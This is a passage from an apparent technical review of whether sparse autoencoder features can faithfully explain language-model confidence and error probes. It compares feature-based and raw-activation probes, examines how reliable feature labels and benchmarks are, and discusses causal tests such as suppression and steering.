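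Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a more demanding test than squared error. They replace the hidden state with its reconstruction and measure how much the language model's loss changes, which weights each error by its effect on later layers. In Llama-3-8B, they find that reconstructions from later layers increase the loss less. But even a reconstruction that left the model's predictions unchanged could have a large w·e, because a probe may respond to something that the model doesn't use to choose its next token. The only reliable check is to compute w·e for that probe, which takes one multiplication per entry. Every explanation should report this value alongside the features.

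The same applies to features that an explanation leaves out. The example has three active features, but Chen and colleagues' SAEs have about 30 active at a time. A tool that shows the top three should also give the sum of the rest, because that sum may be larger than any single contribution shown.

### Exact sums and uncertain names

All the terms together add up exactly to the score. The decomposition can also show how two answers with the same score differ, for example if a feature for city names contributes most to one and a feature for obscure dates contributes most to the other. If a probe trained on RAGTruth got most of its total from a feature for JSON brackets, a developer would see that it was taking a shortcut by detecting the data-to-text task.

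The decomposition can be exact even if the features are meaningless. The equation would hold for a dictionary of random directions with random activations, because e is defined as whatever is left over. It would also hold for two dictionaries that disagree. In the circle example, the first and third features at strength 1 produce the same hidden state as the second at 0.62. A probe would give that state one score, but one SAE might attribute the score to the first and third features and another to the second, and both sums would be correct. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

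The explanation a user reads also depends on the feature labels. Suppose the first feature in the table actually responds to large Commonwealth cities. Its contribution would still be 1.0 and the estimate would still be 0.77. But the tool would tell the user that Sydney resembles other cities that people mistake for capitals, when the probe had only detected a subject on which the model often makes mistakes. The probe would also have raised its estimate for a correct statement about Toronto.

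## Prediction accuracy of sparse features against raw activations

A detector that uses only a few labelled features has a short, complete explanation, but it may rank answers less well than a probe trained on the whole hidden state. The SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the hidden state, and the detector ignores most of the features in that reconstruction. But if one feature closely tracked wrong answers, researchers could estimate its weight from far fewer labelled answers than they need for the 4,096 weights of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

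Measuring how much accuracy is lost by using sparse features instead of raw activations requires comparing two detectors that use the same model, layer, token, labels and test questions. None of the main studies of correctness meets all of these conditions, so the best evidence comes from comparisons on other tasks.

### Features for uncertainty and error on MMLU

Patel and colleagues searched for features tied to uncertainty and to error in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used half of MMLU's 14,042 test questions for the search and kept the other half for evaluation. They sorted answers by whether they were right and whether their entropy was in the lowest quarter (confident) or the highest (uncertain). They then compared each feature's activation in confident right answers with its activation in uncertain right answers, which differ in uncertainty but not in correctness. They made the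 same comparison with confident wrong answers, which differ in correctness and only slightly, if at all, in uncertainty.

A feature passes a comparison if it is more active in the uncertain or wrong answers, with p < 0.05 on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the activations.

| Feature group | More active when uncertain | More active when wrong | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma |
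| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

The procedure discards features that are more active in confident or correct answers. An explanation built from groups of the remaining features could therefore give reasons for a low score, but a high score would only mean that those features were inactive.

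Some of the features may have passed by chance, because Patel and colleagues tested thousands of them without correcting for the number of tests. With a two-sided test, about 25 of every 1,000 features with no real difference would pass a given comparison, so 10,000 such features would produce about 250 false positives, close to the number of incorrectness features in Llama. The confounded group should contain fewer false positives, since its features had to pass twice.

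The groups also depend on the entropy cut-off. When the researchers split the questions at the median instead, so that the middle half was no longer left out, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features (about 19 of 255) stayed in their group, compared with 39% of uncertainty features and 90% of confounded ones. In Gemma, the figures were 16%, 61% and 63%. Most of the incorrectness features that moved joined the confounded group, which grew to 4.6 times its original size in Llama. This is probably because wrong answers in the more confident half still have higher entropy than right ones, so comparing the two also picks up uncertainty.

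### What three features predict

Patel and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on each group's activations at each layer of Llama. At layer 18, three confounded features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for output entropy. The team appears to have chosen this layer based on its result on the evaluation questions, so 0.787 may be slightly too high. The incorrectness features stayed near chance at every layer.

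The three-feature classifier's score can also determine which answers to withhold. Llama gets 62% of the evaluation questions right. If it answers only when the score is at least 0.6, it answers 53% of the questions and gets 81% of those right. The paper gives the number of answers and their accuracy at five thresholds, so we can calculate the accuracy within each range of scores.

| Score | Answers | Share right |
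| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.30 | 728 | 27% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 904 | 36% |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 867 | 45% |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 813 | 51% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 706 | 59% |
| 0.70 or higher | 3,003 | 87% |

The scores are close to calibrated, at least on questions from the same benchmark, so a user could read a score of 0.42 from this classifier as roughly a 42% probability.

The rise from 62% to 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because any score that ranks answers reasonably well will raise accuracy if the model skips half the questions. When Patel and colleagues gave Llama a fifth option, "I don't know", it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right. With a threshold of 0.3, the three features let it answer 90% and get 66% of those right, only about two points better at similar coverage. The paper gives no such figures for entropy, which has the higher AUROC.

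It also doesn't compare the features with a probe on the raw hidden state at layer 18, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using the features. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 for a probe on the same model, but that figure can't serve as the comparison because it comes from prewritten answers to TruthfulQA.

The three features might also be an early estimate of the model's output entropy, since they belong to a group of features that rise with it. An early estimate would still be useful, because the features are available after 18 of the 32 layers, but it would be poor at identifying confident errors. Testing whether entropy and the features together predict better than entropy alone would help show whether the features add any information.

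### One feature against a whole vector

Cho and colleagues are more pessimistic about features. They passed GPT-2's hidden states for TruthfulQA answers through a published SAE with 24,576 features and correlated each feature with correctness. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 307 significant correlations. The strongest was 0.238, so that feature explains under 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explain more than 35%. They conclude that confidence is distributed across many features.

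The paper's comparison doesn't show how widely the signal is spread across features, because it compares a single feature with a probe that uses every entry of the hidden state. If features are uncorrelated, the shares of variance they explain add up, so seven features as strong as the best one would explain about 40%. A classifier trained on the best seven features, or the best 50, would show how widely the signal is spread, but the paper doesn't include one.

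The two results also come from different layers of GPT-2, layer 6 for the SAE and layer 11 for the best probe. In the paper's layer-by-layer results, a probe halfway through GPT-2 has an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.77 at the end. If we assume equal numbers of right and wrong answers and normally distributed activations, the best feature's correlation of 0.238 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. This figure is rough because SAE activations are mostly zero, which is far from a normal distribution. Still, the gap between 0.64 and 0.70 is much smaller than the comparison of 6% with 35% suggests.

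### Classifiers with thousands of features

Dubanowska and colleagues trained classifiers on many features at once, using SAEs for layers 12 to 15 of Llama-2 7B. They compared these classifiers with a logistic regression on raw hidden states, for which they could choose from all the model's layers. The first four rows of the table are for RAGTruth.

| Test data | SAE features | Raw hidden state |
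| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 0.711 | 0.795 |
| Question answering | 0.711 | 0.690 |
| Data-to-text | 0.639 | 0.656 |
| Summaries | 0.618 | 0.638 |
| SQuAD | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Sparse features outperformed raw activations only on question answering, and that lead is too small to mean much. The published figures imply that the test set had 52 hallucinated and 98 faithful answers. The paper calls its measure AUC, but the SAE classifier's 0.711 equals the average of the shares of hallucinated answers (79%) and faithful answers (63%) it classified correctly. Its score therefore seems to be based on yes-or-no predictions rather than a ranking, as does the logistic regression's. Missing two more hallucinations would have lowered the SAE classifier's score to 0.691.

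The two classifiers also had different inputs. The SAE classifier got its best results on question answering and on all tasks by using each feature's highest activation in the prompt and response, while the logistic regression used only the last token. In another version, the researchers kept the 4,096 features that differed most between hallucinated and faithful responses, to match the number of entries in the hidden state. They don't describe doing this for the version with the best results. Even 4,096 features would be far too many for a user to read, so this study doesn't measure the accuracy of a short explanation.

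The detector by Chen and colleagues is more selective, using 100 features, and reaches an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval. Aiersilan's probes on raw hidden states score higher, but the models and test procedures differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using features. The wording of HaluEval answers is enough to tell right from wrong, so 0.93 is weak evidence that the 100 features detect anything about uncertainty.

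### A comparison across 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test. It compares the probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether the answer to a science question is right. It uses the same two language models as Patel and colleagues, and SAEs from the same published collections. Both kinds of probe use the hidden state of the last token at the same layer.

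To build an SAE probe, the researchers average each feature's activation over the "yes" examples and over the "no" examples. They then train a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose two averages differ most. They try five methods on raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

They then imagine someone who tries every method and uses whichever does best on validation data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the test AUROC. With up to 1,024 training examples, this person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUROC would fall slightly. Some of those probes presumably did well on the validation data by luck.

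Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help more in difficult conditions, because each feature might already represent a concept that a probe on raw activations has to learn from examples. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. None of these changes gave SAE probes an advantage on average.

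They also examined the token mismatch that affects the RAGTruth study. SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of tasks, but on 19.6% when the probes could use each feature's highest activation across a text. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token's raw hidden state. Part of the small lead on RAGTruth's question answering may therefore come from looking at more tokens.

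Sparse features had an advantage over raw activations with one kind of bad label. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responds to ungrammatical text. They had three language models regrade 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of the sentences. On those sentences, the single feature matched the new grades more often than a 128-feature probe did, and both matched them much more often than logistic regression on raw activations. All three had about the same accuracy on the regraded data as a whole.

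This could matter for confidence scores, since grading rules such as ROUGE-L also make systematic mistakes. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to reproduce those mistakes, which a classifier with one input is less able to do. However, the result comes from one dataset, and the new grades are themselves language models' judgments.

Readable features can also expose a shortcut, which might justify some loss of accuracy. In a task that asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, one feature had an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period. They then found the same shortcut without an SAE, by running the logistic regression trained on raw activations over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where its output was highest. The SAE made the search more convenient because tools for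 inspecting its features already existed.

### Answerability and transfer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) study whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question, which is a concept closer to confidence. One of their examples gives values for n and u and asks for n × t, which has no answer because t is unknown. They took 2,000 SQuAD questions, half answerable, and searched for the best single feature among about 131,000 at layer 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They also trained a linear probe at the same layer and token.

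On new SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%, so using a single feature instead of the probe roughly doubled the errors. The main results use feature values from before the sparsity rule sets most of them to zero. Using the values from after this step led to the same overall conclusions.

Heindrich and colleagues find that sparse features do not consistently transfer to other datasets better than a probe trained on SQuAD. Some researchers hope that a feature for a general concept will transfer better than a probe fitted to one dataset. A few of the best SQuAD features matched the probe on IDK, a dataset of similar questions, and some did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did poorly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. The probe's transfer accuracy also varied a lot depending on which sample of SQuAD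 it was trained on.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each of the other datasets separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but their search on SQuAD had often missed it. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. A developer without labels from the new kind of question would therefore have trouble knowing which features to use.

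A feature may also respond to a narrower range of inputs than it appears to. Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw probes generally did better than SAE probes on eight tasks with altered data, such as translated text. In one task, a feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

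Using sparse features did not prevent transfer failures on RAGTruth either. Dubanowska and colleagues trained the SAE classifier on one task and tested it on another. In five of the six combinations, it flagged every response as a hallucination.

### How many features carry the signal

These results suggest that the signal is partly concentrated in a few features. Three features came within 0.02 of output entropy on MMLU, and one feature came within about ten points of a linear probe on answerability. But the SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues improved with more features, so the strongest features don't contain all the useful signal.

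A signal that occupies only a few directions in the hidden state can still involve many SAE features. The probes of Cho and colleagues need two to eight directions. If the SAE's dictionary doesn't contain those directions, it takes several features to approximate each one, and a user gets several reasons instead of one. This seems to happen with published SAEs. Heindrich and colleagues found that the directions of their best single features were only slightly similar to the probe's, and that combinations of features came closer.

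A short explanation accounts for less of the score when the signal is spread across more features. If a probe's total depended equally on 100 uncorrelated features, any three of them would account for 3% of the variance in that total across answers. Two answers could then have the same three listed reasons but score 0.42 and 0.90. Every reason listed for "Sydney" could be correct, and the user could still not know why the score was low.

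A developer could avoid this by replacing the probe with a three-feature classifier. The explanation for "Sydney" would then include every term in the score, but the classifier might miss errors that the probe would have caught. Patel and colleagues' results don't show how much accuracy would be lost in predicting correctness on MMLU.

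## Whether features and their labels describe the activations correctly

A classifier with only three features still explains nothing if the features are arbitrary or their labels are wrong. Suppose a user asks where a little-known chemist was born, and a tool adds "Low confidence because the person is unfamiliar" to the language model's answer. The tool added this because a feature labeled "unfamiliar person" was active and lowered the confidence score. The user will conclude that the model has an internal signal for unfamiliar people and that the signal was active.

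The user is right only if the feature corresponds to something in the hidden state and the label describes when the feature is active. The feature's contribution to the score can't show whether either condition holds, because the sum is exact whatever the feature means.

### Learned features against random ones

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial hidden states. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each hidden state by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

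When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One matched only 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth, a TopK SAE, found 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, which is closer to real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the directions, and the others found 7% to 9%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common.

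An SAE can therefore reconstruct hidden states fairly well from the wrong parts. If a real model's signal for unfamiliar people is rarely active, the SAE may have no feature for it. The feature labeled as that signal would then track something that often accompanies obscure names, and the user would wrongly believe the SAE had found the signal.

On real hidden states, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values. The table gives the share of variance explained at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active features.

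| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each feature's direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 |
| Frozen decoder | Each feature's direction | 0.58 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine which inputs activate each feature | 0.60 |

Korznikov and colleagues also scored the labels of 200 features by having a language model predict from each label which of 100 passages would activate the feature. For SAEs with a rule similar to TopK, the predictions were right 90% of the time with full training and 88% with the soft-frozen decoder. A probe using only the single best feature for a concept had an accuracy of 0.70 both with full training and with a frozen decoder. The researchers conclude that such scores don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they describe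 this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

The soft-frozen SAE, which accounts for most of the near-ties, can still learn a good deal. Its encoder trains freely, and a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7. The fully trained features averaged 0.90, so at least two thirds of them must have scored above 0.7.

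Training matters for labels, but a high label score is weak evidence about the model, because an SAE whose directions can't move far from random starting points produces labels that score just as well. The score of 0.88 for "unfamiliar person" therefore does not prove that the model represents unfamiliarity as a unit of its own.

### Dictionaries that change between training runs

SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the same model and data from different starts. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In five of their ten models, 47% to 63% of all features were shared, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 features whose removal most increased the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47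 of these 50 had no match in another run.

The cause is a few entries of the hidden state that take extremely large values at certain tokens, often the first. They put most of the variance, up to 99.9%, along a single direction, which an SAE can reconstruct in many ways. Suppose a hidden state is 10 units long and points along the first axis. One feature with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10 reproduces it. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and activations of 8.33 each also reproduce it, because their second entries cancel. Infinitely many other pairs also work. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so if the limit allows two features, TopK does not penalize using a pair instead of the single feature.

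A penalty on the size of activations favors it, since 10 is less than 8.33 + 8.33. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised sharing to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The problem also varies by model. Without correction, 87% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 56% in Llama-3.1-8B.

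These corrections stabilise the most important features but not the whole dictionary. Only 44% to 68% of all features recurred when the dominant direction was handled separately. Korznikov and colleagues note that this is a familiar problem in the mathematics of sparse dictionaries, because the data alone often don't determine a unique solution. They also cite a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Delisle and Tan, however, cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the spaces that features span largely recur even when individual features don't, and that the stable features carry most of the useful signal.

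In the chemist example, a second SAE might attribute the same score to "Central European surnames" and "nineteenth-century science". The user would wrongly believe that unfamiliarity was the reason, when it was only one of several possible explanations. Developers could guard against this by training several SAEs and showing only reasons whose features recur across them.

Large activations also distort the share of variance explained. Delisle and Tan split the unexplained share into two parts:

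U = w₁U₁ + (1 − w₁)U₂

Here w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, U₁ is the unexplained share along that direction, and U₂ is the unexplained share everywhere else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w₁ is about 0.0011, U₁ is close to zero and U₂ is 0.33, so U is about 0.0004. The SAE explains 99.96% of the variance overall but leaves a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the language model's signal for unfamiliar people is in that third, no feature can represent it. A user who saw "99.96% explained" would wrongly assume that the listed features covered nearly everything the probe could detect. The distortion was much smaller in the published SAEs that Delisle and Tan checked. In one collection for Gemma models, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the overall figure.

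### A bound on what the reconstruction loses

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal turn their loss-based test of reconstructions into a bound on the original model's loss. They first run the SAE on separate calibration text and collect every feature that becomes active. Their substitute model replaces the hidden state at one layer with a reconstruction that uses only features from this pool. They then show that

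L(model) ≤ L(substitute) + G + Δη

where L is the average loss on new text and G is the average difference in loss between the original model and one that uses the full reconstruction. The last term covers text that needs a feature from outside the pool. This happens with probability η, and it can change the loss by at most Δ, the width of the range of possible losses.

Researchers can only estimate these quantities from a sample, so the final bound includes a margin for sampling error. Suppose the substitute's measured loss is 5 bits per token, G is 0.5, Δ is 20 and η is 0.02. The first three terms add up to 5.9. With 10,000 test sequences and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.88, so the bound is about 6.8 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among 131,072 tokens would give a loss of 17 bits per token.

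The result holds only if the model and the SAE stay fixed, the test sequences are drawn independently at random from the text the bound is meant to cover, and the calibration text is separate from the test sequences. The loss must also have an upper limit, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ensure by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction.

They count a certificate as informative if the bound is lower than the loss from uniform guessing, and they achieve this for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. This is a low standard, since G in the example could rise by 10 bits and the SAE would still pass. They acknowledge that measuring the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss, and they use the SAE to compute the bound only because they want to test the SAE.

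The loss is also a poor guide to uncertainty, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If that token is Canberra, with a probability of 0.35, the loss is the same whether Sydney has 0.40 or the remaining 0.65 is spread evenly over three other cities. A reconstruction could therefore lose the fact that two candidates had similar probabilities without increasing G.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the meaning of individual features is out of scope. A certificate for the SAE with the feature labeled "unfamiliar person" would support a claim about average prediction over a body of text, but not the accuracy of the label or of the reconstruction of this one hidden state.

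### Features that stay inactive when they should respond

Labels usually come from passages that activate a feature, so they contain no information about the passages it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such misses. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of those activate the feature. They don't show the model a label, because if the label were wrong, the feature might fail to activate on text written from it for that reason alone.

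Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but 82 of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. People rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature, so bad test passages can't explain most of the misses. The true share of insensitive features may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped responding to shortened passages. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled remained.

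One known cause is absorption. Training an SAE for sparsity favors using one feature instead of two, so a general "math" feature may be inactive whenever a more specific "algebra" feature is active. An "unfamiliar person" feature could likewise be inactive for obscure footballers if the SAE has a separate feature for them.

Rewording a text can also switch a feature off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether features stayed active when the text was paraphrased. They focused on rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of hidden states. With 32 features allowed per token, a rare feature stayed active 65% of the time on average. With 128 allowed, this fell to 50%, even though the reconstruction improved. A larger limit admits more features that are barely above the cutoff, and a small change in wording can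 push them below it. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Some of these losses may be legitimate, since a rare feature can represent the wording itself.

An insensitive feature misleads users mostly when it fails to activate. If the tool gives no warning about a second chemist, the user may think the model has good information about that person, when the feature only failed to activate. The user may also reword the first question, see the warning disappear, and conclude that the model now has the answer.

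### Labels that describe the wrong pattern

A feature can respond reliably and still have the wrong label. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-5 had labelled "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" They had a language model write a sentence to fit the label, in which an analyst "checks" figures and "signs" a report, and the feature's activation was zero. Their system, which they train using feature activations as feedback, labelled the feature as responding to film titles that contain the word "Hates". A sentence with three such titles gave an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest value on record for the feature. They don't give a result for "hates" in an ordinary sentence, so the evidence that the feature responds to the word is stronger than the evidence that the film titles matter.

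The problem affects more than one feature. He and colleagues measured how well text written from a label activates the feature that the label describes. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the default labels in Neuronpedia, a public database of features, scored 34%. Labels by GPT-5 scored 54%, and those by He and colleagues scored 58%. Label errors don't explain every failure, because some features don't activate reliably even on text that fits them, which lowers all three scores. But the features were the same each time, so the difference between 34% and 58% comes from the labels.

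*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding such errors, distinguishes two faults in labels and two in features. The table applies these four faults to the chemist, with invented examples of what the feature might really respond to.

| Fault | What activates "unfamiliar person" | What the user would wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label misses a pattern in spelling | Surnames with unusual letter combinations | The model knows little about this chemist |
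| The label misses the context | Any name in the style of an obituary | A better-known person would have scored higher in the same text |
| Two features split a concept arbitrarily | About half of all obscure people, with no clear rule | The model knows the people in the other half |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | Unrelated passages, some of them about obscure people | The low score has a reason that fits in a sentence |

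Language models often both write labels and grade them, so an error that two models share can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues use three scores to compare labels from three language models, then direct people to the features most worth inspecting. They acknowledge that the models may agree because they share the same biases.

Average label scores can also hide errors in the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that features with the largest share of total activation are systematically harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of others. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, but an average that counts thousands of features equally gives these ten almost no weight. Features with large activations also tend to contribute more to a probe's score,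 so the first feature a user sees in an explanation may have one of the least reliable labels.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Developers choose between SAEs using benchmarks, most often a collection called SAEBench. Chanin (2026) checked six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends dropping two. In one, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male, then zero the features for the unwanted attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. In the other, they zero the features most important to one probe and check whether probes for related classes are unaffected. With 500 features zeroed, scores on these tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean training makes an SAE worse.

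The other tests are noisier than researchers have assumed. Chanin trained each of four similar SAEs from three random starts, and only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and the most reliable of the other three was a version of probing with the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

The label test was fairly stable. Chanin estimates that, for an SAE at the Gemma-2-2B layer that Korznikov and colleagues used, scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to mean much. The 0.02 difference between fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs is barely larger. But Chanin could not compare label scores with the truth, because artificial features have no meaning that a label could describe. A label score may be repeatable and still fail to detect wrong labels. If a tool's developers chose its SAE for a slightly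 higher score, users have little reason to trust its label "unfamiliar person" more than a label from the runner-up.

### Labels that pass stricter tests

The best evidence in favour of labels comes from a study of clinical trials. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B to predict from a trial's written plan whether it would finish or stop early. As controls, Shen repeated the procedure with the model's ordinary neurons (here, the positive entries of its hidden state) and with a dictionary of untrained random directions.

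One test compares features with the marks of experts, who had labeled 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse, in the entry requirements of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The measure was F1, which is high only if a feature finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The chosen SAE feature scored above 0.5 for 58 attributes, the chosen random direction for 19, and the chosen neuron for 5. Random directions may have beaten neurons partly because Shen could choose from 65,536 of them but only 4,096 neurons.

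In a separate test of the features that the probe uses, a language model gets only a feature's name and must pick out the passages that activate the feature. The harder version includes passages that activate it only weakly.

| Type of feature | Names that pass | Names that pass the harder version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE features | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

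The same language model wrote the names and judged them, so shared errors may have inflated these figures. But those errors would probably have raised the controls' figures too, and the comparison with experts doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The results also fit those of Korznikov and colleagues better than they first appear to. Shen's random directions and the frozen encoder both determine when a feature is active, and both produced far fewer features with good labels. The near-tie in label scores came from an SAE with a trained encoder.

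Shen also gave another language model the named features, along with how each had related to outcomes in past trials. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on trials that finished and trials that stopped early, rose from 61% to 71%. With the names alone, it was 59%. The gain therefore depended on the information about past outcomes, and it isn't independent proof that the names are right.

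Even in this favourable setting, more than half of the SAE features in the probe fail the easier test, and only 1,772 of the 11,082 named features in the full dictionary passed. Shen builds explanations only from names that pass, an approach other developers could copy. The restriction lowers balanced accuracy, averaged over five prediction tasks, from 73% for a probe that uses the full activations of the named features to 69% for one that records only whether each verified concept is present.

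Testing "unfamiliar person" in the same way would require passages about obscure and famous people that match in style, length and subject, so that obscurity is the only consistent difference. The test passages should also resemble the text the tool will run on. Shen verified labels only on trial entry requirements, and a label that holds for encyclopedia articles may not hold for a chatbot's answer about a chemist.

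## Whether changing the features changes the model's uncertainty or errors

Suppose the label "unfamiliar person" passes the tests above, so the feature is active when a question concerns an obscure person. The tool can then correctly report that this feature lowered the score for the answer about the chemist. This doesn't show that unfamiliarity made the language model uncertain or led it to name the wrong birthplace. To test either claim, researchers have to change the feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

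### Suppression, steering and ablation

Suppressing a feature means subtracting its activation times its direction from the hidden state. The later layers then run on the altered hidden state. If the feature is inactive, nothing changes.

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state, whether or not the feature is active. It can show what effects the feature can have, but it may produce hidden states that never occur when the model processes ordinary text. Suppression is the better test of what a feature contributed to an answer the model has already given.

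Ablation means removing any part of a model, from one feature to a whole layer. Zero-ablation replaces the part's output with zeros, and mean-ablation replaces it with its average.

All these interventions need a control, because almost any change to a hidden state can alter the output a little. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied features that seemed, from the model's weights, to promote a group of related tokens. They suppressed each feature and measured the change in the model's raw score for the token it promoted most. As a control, they did the same with a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no such group of tokens. The token-promoting feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the token-promoting features and at most 0.13 for the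 controls.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) defines a quantity as "readable" if a linear probe can recover it above chance, and as "causal" only if an edit along the probe's direction changes the answer's score by more than matched control edits do.

### Why a feature can predict an error without causing it

A feature and an error can have a common cause. If the training data contained little about the chemist, the model may not have learned the birthplace, and the same gap may activate the "unfamiliar person" feature. The feature then predicts the error well, but suppressing it won't correct the error because the model still lacks the birthplace.

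A classifier can also leave out a feature that does cause errors. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes a chain in which one variable causes a second, which causes a response. The first variable adds no information once a classifier has the second. In a language model, a feature at layer 10 might lead to an error only by activating another feature at layer 20. A sparse classifier could give the earlier feature a weight of zero, and an explanation built from that classifier would omit it.

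*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In middle layers, replacing the objects' hidden states changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could recover the count, but replacing the hidden states no longer affected the answer.

An SAE feature's contribution to a probe's prediction can differ from its effect on the language model because the two depend on different vectors. A feature with activation z and direction d adds z(w·d) to the total of a linear probe with weights w. To estimate the feature's effect on the language model, researchers replace w with the gradient g, which measures how fast a chosen output changes as each entry of the hidden state changes. Suppressing the feature at one token should change that output by about −z(g·d). In the earlier Sydney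 example, the feature labelled "largest cities that are not capitals" had an activation of 4.0 and added 1.0 to the probe's total. If g·d were 0.01 for the model's preference for Sydney over Canberra, suppressing the feature would reduce that preference by only about 0.04.

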